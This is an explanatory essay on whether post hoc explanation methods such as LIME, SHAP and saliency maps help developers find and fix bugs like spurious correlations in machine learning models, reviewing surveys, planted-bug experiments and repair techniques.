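Explanation methods such as LIME run the model on altered copies of an input, which can be unlike anything in the training data. Freiesleben and König consider this a serious problem for most purposes, because the model was not trained on such inputs and its outputs for them mean little. They accept such inputs for debugging and robustness checks, where a developer may want to know how the model behaves on them.

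Residual analysis, the method that exposed the PAY_0 problem, requires the true outcomes. A developer has these for the training data, but a bank may wait months to learn whether a new borrower repays. Comparing errors across groups can also reveal discrimination. Hall and colleagues tested another model of the Taiwanese data and found that it met the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for detecting unequal treatment of groups. But among the customers whom the model expected to pay, women defaulted at 79% of the men's rate. Men may therefore have been getting credit that they could not repay, possibly at women's expense. Hall and colleagues suggested slightly changing the cutoff between approval and refusal.

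Hall and colleagues advise against using explanations as the main test for discrimination. American law generally keeps characteristics such as sex out of credit models, and feature attribution can only score features that are in the model. Explanations become useful after a test has found a disparity, for example by showing which permitted features contribute most to it.

A benchmark model is a simple, trusted model that developers compare with the complex one. If the complex model does no better overall, there is little reason to use it. If it does better, the cases that only the simple model gets right are a good place to look for bugs. In *Residual analysis for model debugging*, Hall compared a linear model with a gradient boosting model constrained so that a longer payment delay could never lower the predicted risk. The constraint made the model easier to explain, but debugging still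 found that it relied too heavily on its most important features and had security problems.

The fourth method is a security audit, in which testers try known attacks on the model, such as manipulating its outputs or extracting private training data.

Once developers find a problem, they can add more representative training data, reweight the existing data, or change the decision cutoff. They can also leave the model unchanged and add safeguards. A model assertion is a rule that checks or overrides an output, for example by looking up a customer's age before the system shows an advertisement for alcohol. Monitoring repeats the tests at regular intervals after deployment, and anomaly detection flags strange inputs as they arrive.

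Very few of these debugging tools depend on a post hoc explanation. Sensitivity analysis needs only a model that the tester can run, and residuals and benchmarks need only outputs and true outcomes. Assertions and monitoring work on a black box, but editing by hand requires a model that people can read, such as a decision tree. Some tools, such as partial dependence plots, are used for both explanation and debugging. Hall and colleagues list these plots under explanation, and Hall and Burt list them under sensitivity analysis.

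Hall and Burt nevertheless call transparency "typically a prerequisite for debugging". Judging by their own list, that claim seems too strong for detecting a failure. It is more plausible for finding the cause, because knowing that the bank refuses rich pensioners does not tell a developer which part of the model to change.

### A rival division: developers and users

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, treat debugging as one purpose of explanation. They divide the field into two "cultures" according to who reads the explanations. RED explanations are for developers and researchers, who want to **r**esearch the data, **e**xplore the model or **d**ebug it. BLUE explanations are for users such as bank customers and patients, and concern responsi**b**le models, **l**egal issues, tr**u**st and **e**thics. The colours also allude to the red teams that attack computer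 systems to find weaknesses and the blue teams that defend them.

Biecek and Samek illustrate the difference with a model that estimates the risk of dying from Covid-19 and helps decide who gets vaccinated first. A patient or doctor wants to know whether to trust the estimate. A developer wants to test and correct the model, and a researcher might use it to learn about a disease that is still poorly understood. Some methods serve both cultures. Biecek and Samek suggest calling these methods purple and give SHAP as the most popular example.

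| | Audience | Timing | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Hall and colleagues) | Anyone who needs to understand the model or appeal against a decision | Before and after deployment | People understand the model or its output |
| Debugging (Hall and colleagues) | Developers and people who manage the model's risks | Before deployment, then at intervals | The team finds errors and repairs them |
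| RED explanation (Biecek and Samek) | Developers and researchers | Mostly during training | The explanation is faithful and leads to useful action |
| BLUE explanation (Biecek and Samek) | Users, customers and patients | Mostly while the model is in use | The explanation is simple and easy to understand |

The two schemes conflict less than they seem to, because Hall and colleagues separate explaining from debugging, while Biecek and Samek sort explanations by their readers. In the PAY_0 case, the Shapley ranking is an explanation under both schemes, and Biecek and Samek would call it RED because a developer used it to look for faults. The residual plot revealed the errors but has no obvious place in Biecek and Samek's scheme. Hall and colleagues' division is more useful for judging how much explanations contribute to debugging, because it allows a comparison between testing with and without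 explanations. If every tool that finds a bug counted as an explanation, explanations would contribute to debugging by definition.

Biecek and Samek are right that a good explanation for one reader can be a poor one for another. Freiesleben and König give the example of a counterfactual explanation that tells a rejected applicant they would have been accepted if they were ten years younger. This is useless to an applicant who wants to know how to qualify next time, but it could help one who wants to contest the decision as age discrimination. A developer looking for a bug would presumably want to see it too.

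The division also affects how researchers should evaluate a method. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers often demand studies with a wide range of users, even for tools that only developers will see. They would rather ask whether a method brings a measurable benefit to its intended readers. That is sensible, but an experiment with developers is still a good way to measure the benefit of a tool made for them.

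They also argue that Rudin's case against explaining black boxes applies only to BLUE explanations, which is only partly true. Rudin's central objection, that an explanation must be wrong about the model for some inputs, holds for every reader. But a developer can run the model again to check what an explanation suggests, while a customer who was refused usually has to trust it.

### Who uses explanations in practice

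A 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues pointed to internal troubleshooting, but later surveys give a more mixed picture. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people about a recent project in which they had used post hoc methods, allowing several answers to most questions. Eighteen wanted to debug and improve the model, 20 wanted to increase trust, and 20 wanted to understand patterns in data. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. The intended readers were machine learning researchers and practitioners in 21 cases, experts in other fields in 17, and non-experts in 10.

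Most respondents found the explanations helpful, 15 of them significantly and 11 moderately. But 15 also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. This lack of checking is a serious problem for anyone looking for a bug. The sample is also small and mostly academic, with 24 respondents at universities and six in industry, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer.

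Interviews in the news industry found much less use of explanation algorithms. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff about the systems that recommend articles to readers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *LA Times* and *Der Spiegel*. No organisation reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose, although one product manager guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Debugging was mostly manual. One engineer described selecting a few users and checking what the model recommended to them.

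At one organisation, the recommender paired an article about arson attacks on a synagogue in New York with one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected that this might be inappropriate. They saw the problem without an explanation of the model. Newsrooms often handle such problems with business rules, which work like model assertions. One organisation, for instance, removes political programmes from some of its recommendations. Many interviewees were open to explanation tools but had more urgent problems, such as poor data infrastructure and small teams.

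The Bank of England survey described in the previous section found that explanation methods are far more common in British finance, where more than half of the firms use three or more. Testing is even more common, with 88% of the firms that use AI monitoring accuracy or similar measures. Yet 46% of firms that use or plan to use AI said they only partly understood their AI technologies, largely because other companies had built the models. Many financial firms can thus measure a model's performance without fully understanding the model, as banks could with their early fraud detectors.

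Banks have a regulatory reason to both explain and debug their models. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) divides validation into checking whether a model's design is conceptually sound, whether its outcomes are accurate, and whether it keeps working over time. Explanations can help with the first check, while the other two rely mainly on testing and monitoring.

These surveys may miss some of the most effective debugging methods. Biecek and Samek suspect that companies keep their best methods secret because better models give them an advantage over competitors.

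### From a failed test to a repair

Once a test has found a failure, an explanation may suggest its cause, but the developer has to choose the explanation well. In the case of the bank's wealthy pensioner, the test showed that an applicant with no income and $2 million in savings scores 0. Shapley values with a baseline of no income and no savings give both features a score of 0, which is correct but doesn't help here. A counterfactual explanation is more useful because it shows that the bank would have lent to this applicant with a yearly income of only $3,000 (2 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 40 = 2.52, just above the cutoff of 2.5). So small an income should matter little for someone with $2 million, so the developer suspects that the model counts savings only in combination with income.

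An experiment can check this. The developer keeps income at zero, tries different amounts of savings and gets a score of 0 every time, which confirms the suspicion. One possible repair is to let savings count on their own:

f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₂

The pensioner now scores 4 and gets the loan. The developer must run all the tests again, because the repair also affects other people. Someone with an income of $40,000 and savings of $50,000 used to score 2.4 and now scores exactly 2.5, enough for a loan. Only repayment data can show whether lending to such people is a good idea.

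The explanation step in debugging is optional, as a case from IBM shows. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on filling in missing code. It completed a missing line correctly on the first attempt only 15% of the time. They read the failed answers and saw that the code was mostly right but the indentation was wrong. They traced this to the training data, in which the missing pieces began and ended at logical boundaries and so rarely contained indentation. When they cut the code at random points instead and trained on the new data, the success rate rose to 72%. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the base version of the model rather than the version they had first tested, but the improvement is large and fits the suspected cause.

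In another case, Shbita and colleagues tested a suspected cause without any explanation of the model's workings. A model wrote correct database queries in a language called GraphQL only about 20% of the time, and better prompts raised this to just 27%. They then added the test questions to the training data. Accuracy rose to 96%, which showed that the model could learn such queries but had seen too few of them. The 96% doesn't measure the model's ability, since it had seen the answers. To fix the problem, they trained the model on 10,000 separate examples mixed with about a million others, which brought accuracy to 60%.

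Sometimes a model scores poorly because the test is faulty. When several models failed on the same part of a question-answering benchmark, Shbita and colleagues suspected the benchmark and compared its scores with human experts' judgements. They re-examined the reference answers and adjusted the automated grading, and one model's correctness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90 without any change to the model.

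## Do explanations help to find and fix bugs?

Explanations have exposed several faults that accuracy scores missed, and researchers often cite these cases as evidence that explanations help with debugging. In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

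Ribeiro and colleagues then asked 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course to assess the classifier. The students first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. It got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations for the same pictures, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

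This is a large effect, but the task was easy. The fault was visible, it determined nearly every answer, and both mistakes were evidence of it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

A text classifier from the same research, which sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, had a fault that nobody had planted. It was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57% accurate. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original test data (89%) but better on the web pages (69%), so a developer who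 went by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

### Clever Hans

Researchers call a model that relies on a spurious signal a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found such a model trained on photographs from a widely used collection of 9,963. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature attribution method that divides the model's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. For some horse pictures, the highest scores were in the lower left corner, on a small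 tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed until then.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this suspicion with a counterfactual experiment. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the classifier much less confident, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the heat map. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations can support debugging only if they lead to falsifiable claims, which a test could prove wrong. "The classifier relies on the tag" is such a claim, because removing the tag might have made no difference.

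Inspecting heat maps one by one takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes heat maps for a large set of images and clusters them by similarity. A person then looks at each cluster to see what strategy it represents. For the horse pictures, SpRAy produced four clusters: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, one for source tags in upright pictures, and one for source tags in wide pictures.

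SpRAy also revealed a fault in a second model, a neural network that accepted only square images. The researchers had padded non-square images to fit, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was usually a plain blue continuation of the sky. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing the type of padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this fault when they checked heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand.

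### Testing heat maps on planted bugs

These successes leave open how often explanations miss a bug. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs in image classifiers and checked which ones would show up in heat maps. They distinguished three classes of bug:

- Data contamination is a defect in the training data, such as a spurious signal or wrong labels.
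- Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, for example when faulty code accidentally resets some of the weights.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the input to the finished model, such as a kind of image that was absent from the training data.

To create a spurious signal, researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

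Adebayo and colleagues produced heat maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a target map that highlighted the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. They found scores from 0.78 to 0.98 and concluded that the methods can reveal this bug.

That comparison was lenient, because the target depended partly on each method's own heat map of the empty background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a stricter target that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the top score of 0.98 on the lenient test. Most of the heat maps emphasised the background, but less clearly than the lenient scores suggest.

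Wrong labels were much harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network after flipping the labels of 10% of the training images. For an affected image, they compared this network's heat map with that of a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer looking at the heat map would see almost no sign of the wrong label. Training-point ranking suits this bug better. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Koh and Liang also flipped 10% of the labels and used influence functions to help find them.

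For model contamination, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting from the top layer, and some methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. For test-time contamination, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photographs. The heat maps often looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing. With integrated gradients, the SSIM was about 0.7 for all three networks, but the ranking of the pixels had almost no correlation with the ranking for the network trained on clothing. A computer could therefore detect the difference easily, though a person looking at the heat maps might not.

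Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and heat maps from one of three methods. They then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3, depending on the method. Models trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as the reason and seldom mentioned the heat maps. They also rejected the model with a reset top layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds because of the predictions.

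The model with the spurious backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. So the heat maps had some effect on the one bug for which people most needed them. Idahl and colleagues point out that ordinary performance measures can detect a bug that makes predictions wrong. Explanations are more valuable when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. The participants' reliance on predictions may be specific to dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on predictions in a subject they know nothing about.

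### When nobody knows what to look for

Unlike the researchers in the background experiment, who had planted the signal themselves, an engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know which signal to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

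The researchers planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with one class. In the hand X-rays, which were used to estimate age, a hospital tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a model had learned a signal, the researchers took images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes. They added the signal and counted how many images moved to the associated class. If more than 85% did, they called the model spurious. If fewer than 10% did for every signal and class, they called it normal. They then calculated three measures of reliability for each explanation method:

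- Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal models' explanations of an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual about the spurious model.
- False alarm compares the two models' explanations of an image with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model would appear to rely on a signal it ignores.

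The table shows the average SSIM for the tag in hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive values as it works backwards through the network.

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
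| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when the spurious model relied on it. They also tended to highlight it for the normal model, which did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation was the best detector but also gave the most false alarms. None of the methods detected the blur well.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps of clean images would not alert an engineer to an unknown signal. The scores support this only for guided backpropagation. With the other three methods, the spurious model's heat maps did look different from those of the sound model, since the researchers' own rule of thumb counts an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The conclusion is still plausible, because an engineer normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a heat map of an image without a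 tag cannot highlight the tag.

TCAV, which tests for a concept chosen by the user, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the spurious and normal models gave similar results. With influence functions, the top-ranked training examples included more images containing the signal when the model was spurious, but a user had to know the signal to choose a suitable test image.

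The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They randomly assigned participants either to receive a warning about possible spurious signals or to receive none. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
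|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers gave that rating might well release the model. The warning alone didn't help either, since people who received it without any explanation rated the normal model 3 and the spurious one 4.

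### Why the source tag was easier to find

Whether the signal was already known explains much of the gap between the success stories and these experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow, and nearly half of their students suspected it before seeing any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues knew about the sky and the bamboo. But Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the source tag, so unknown signals can be discovered.

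They succeeded under favourable conditions. They looked at horse pictures, many of which contained the tag, and at the scores for the class "horse". The tag was easy to see and obviously had nothing to do with horses. Adebayo and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the scores for the class it goes with. Someone who doesn't suspect a particular signal has to find the right images and class by luck or by looking at a great many images.

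Idahl and colleagues show that finding a bug by reading explanations can take a lot of luck. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews, so that the word became a perfect sign of a positive review. A language model trained on the rest learned this false rule, and its accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, and explanations of the others gave no hint of the problem. A developer who read 20 randomly chosen explanations would have about a 49% chance of seeing the word at least once, and would need to read about 90 to raise that chance to 95%. By comparison, when a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, a developer who looks at ten of them at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag.

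Many user studies avoid this difficulty by showing participants only examples that contain the bug. Idahl and colleagues therefore propose a shared benchmark of models with verified bugs, which would also measure how quickly people find them. The planted signals should look natural. An earlier dataset inserted the word "text" at random into positive reviews and "video" into negative ones, which made the sentences ungrammatical and the trick easy to spot without an explanation.

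Once a developer suspects a particular signal, the counterfactual experiment is usually a better test than another explanation. If the engineer in the example suspected the hospital tag, she could paste it onto other X-rays and count how many diagnoses changed, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their spurious models. Explanations would be most useful for finding a signal to suspect, but they performed worst at that task.

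### Watermarks that light up regardless

A more recent experiment casts doubt even on the heat map of the horse picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

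The networks trained on the first version did rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If heat maps show what a model has learned, they should have emphasised the watermark much more for these networks than for the others.

The explanations hardly differed between networks for which the watermark had been useful in training and those for which it had been useless. With all five attribution methods, including the LRP settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in every version, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while its usefulness during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection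 filter, which does not use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, or how strongly something stands out in the image. They repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks performed as well as before, but two of the methods now assigned less importance to the bright watermark than to the same area without it.

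Cutting and pasting the source tag changed the horse classifier's answers, so the classifier did rely on the tag. But its heat map might have looked much the same if it had ignored the tag. The new experiment is limited too, because Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network with default settings. Their networks still had an AUC of 0.86 on images without watermarks, so they relied on the watermark only in part. A stronger dependence might have shown up more clearly.

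An experiment with sound recordings had a more encouraging result. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise happy speech from recordings with added coughs. Explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. A model trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to a cough, but much more to the word "great". A developer who listened to the highlighted parts would probably have noticed the difference between the models.

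Researchers have begun to use statistical tests instead of inspecting single heat maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance across a whole dataset and testing whether the rankings differ between models. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) proposes a quick check that uses existing examples. If a developer suspects that a model treats "movie" as a sign of a positive review, they select negative reviews that contain the word and count how often the model classifies them as positive. If this happens significantly more often than for comparable reviews without the word, the suspicion is worth a full counterfactual experiment. The check needs examples that contradict the false rule. The training data that Idahl and colleagues built contained none, so a developer would have had to find negative reviews with "movie" elsewhere.

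### Using explanations to repair a model

For some bugs, an explanation directly shows what to fix. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers without machine learning expertise to improve the classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism. In each round, a worker saw LIME explanations for ten posts and marked words that seemed irrelevant to the subject. The researchers then removed those words and retrained the classifier. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers were clearly more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Accuracy improved more when an algorithm chose posts that covered many different important words than when posts were chosen at random.

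Developers can delete a word from the data but cannot remove a patch of snow from a network's input so easily. One alternative is to penalise the network during training for relying on the wrong pixels. Ross and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) explains that it compares the gradient with a mask that marks the irrelevant area. In simplified form, training minimises

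prediction error + λ × (sum of squared gradients for the marked pixels)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model for X-rays calculates w₁ × tag + w₂ × lesion, and the tag and the lesion always appear together in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data equally well. The gradient for the tag is w₁, so the penalty is λ × w₁². It is lowest when w₁ is 0, and training moves all the weight to the lesion. In a deep network the penalty is less reliable, because a gradient can be zero at a point even though the feature determined the output, as with the capped credit score.

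Someone also has to mark the irrelevant pixels in the training images. Newer methods, called ClArC, require only that each image be labelled as having or not having the artefact, such as a tag. Like TCAV, these methods find the direction v that represents the artefact in one of the network's layers. RR-ClArC adds a penalty based on the square of TCAV's sensitivity, (∇h(a) · v)². P-ClArC sets the component along v to the same value for every image, so that later layers can no longer use it, and then retrains those layers.

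People can also correct a model by judging its explanations. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a program alters each training image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert says whether the correct answer has changed too. If a model recognises smiles partly by a watermark, the program might change its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark and leaving the mouth unchanged. The expert says that the person still isn't smiling, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with that label, which gives the model an example that contradicts its false rule.

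*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two methods that do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group, where a group is a combination of class and signal, such as cancer images from one hospital. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.

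The task was deliberately hard. In most of the datasets, only 10 or 20 of the 1,000 images available for training and validation contradicted the spurious pattern. The table shows selected results as percentage accuracy, averaged over the groups so that each group counts equally.

| Task and spurious signal | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
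| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (both classes affected) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (one class affected) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

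The explanation-based methods usually did better, and CFKD scored highest in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tested. But in one of the cancer settings, neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD improved the average, and with CFKD the accuracy for the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

The comparison probably also favours CFKD somewhat. Bender helped to develop it, and the "expert" in these experiments was a second model trained on balanced data, which may be more consistent than a busy pathologist. DFR normally uses held-out data, but in most settings here it had to reuse 32 training images.

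Every method except CFKD also required labels showing which images contained the signal, and the results in the table are for perfect labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, but this worked consistently only for simple artificial images of squares. For hair colour, they got no usable labels. SpRAy often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender, and it grouped some tissue images by a black bar at the edge. A repair based on imperfect labels can make a model worse. For follicles, RR-ClArC raised the accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy.

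Some methods remove a learned artefact without retraining. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes one that identifies the part of a network's internal activity that carries the artefact and subtracts its contribution from the output. This part separated Clever Hans cases from others with an AUC of 0.91, but it also contained some legitimate evidence, which the subtraction removed.

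*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a correction that needs neither retraining nor labels for the signal. It raised accuracy for the worst group from 46% to 64% on Waterbirds, a standard test in which most birds appear in front of a matching land or water background, and from 43% to 54% on a set of celebrity portraits. Methods that retrain the model with group labels reach 87% to 93% on Waterbirds and 81% to 89% on the portraits, although their Waterbirds results come from a larger network. Retraining is therefore the better choice for a developer who can collect such labels, and the quick correction is mainly useful for a system already in use that nobody can retrain.

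## Why can an explanation be wrong about the model?

A heat map can look convincing and still reveal almost nothing about the network, because most of what it shows comes from the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector. They designed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the model, both of which compare the trained network with one that has learned nothing useful. If a method gives the same explanations for both networks, those explanations cannot help anyone debug either one.

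### Tests that scramble the network

The weight-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output to the input. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a large network for photographs and to smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this suggests, because its maps for photographs scored about as high on SSIM, one measure of similarity, as those of the two methods that failed.

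With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, changed almost immediately. A person looking at the brightness of the map could easily miss this change, although comparing the signed scores numerically would detect it.

The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero in every network, trained or random. If the picture is a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, so the map has the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned.

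In the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They compare this with assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of a scan stays the same after a model is trained on the random diagnoses, it does not explain the connection between scans and diagnoses.

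The gradient maps changed substantially in this test, and the Grad-CAM maps became patchier. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The integrated gradients maps also kept the digit's shape, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass both, since its output would change with every new network.

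Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that even a failed sanity check may be due to the test images. If an image contains only a digit, an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even though the method depends on the network.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a particular part of the image. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both objects for an untrained one. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit.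 The maps for each network highlighted the object it was trained to recognise.

This shows that guided backpropagation does not completely ignore the network. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, compared the maps by eye and did not repeat the label test. Many real photographs also contain one main object, and in that case a map of an untrained network looks right. The X-ray experiments in the previous section also give reason to doubt guided backpropagation, which gave the most false alarms there.

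The plain gradient also passed the new tests, so the tests were no reason to prefer either method. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from this dispute that no such test can show that a method is good or bad in general, because the result depends on the method, model and task together. The method that does best on artificial tasks with known right answers may also not do best on real data.

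### Opposite models with the same attribution

A method can also depend on the model, do its calculation correctly and still mislead people who use the result to predict the model's behaviour. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, where x is income in units of $50,000. Bank A uses

A(x) = x

and bank B uses

B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x above that

so its score rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at x = 1. An applicant with x = 1 asks each bank for an attribution, measured from a baseline of 0.

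Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the applicant. Income is the only feature, so Shapley values and integrated gradients must give it the entire difference of 1 at both banks. At bank B, the gradient is 3 along the first half of the path and −1 along the second, so it averages 1. Yet a small pay rise would increase the applicant's score at bank A and reduce it at bank B.

Conversely, two models can behave the same near an input and still get different attributions. Suppose bank C's formula agrees with bank A's from x = 0.8 upwards but gives 0.5 to people with no income. Income then gets an attribution of only 0.5 at bank C, although a small pay rise has the same effect at both banks.

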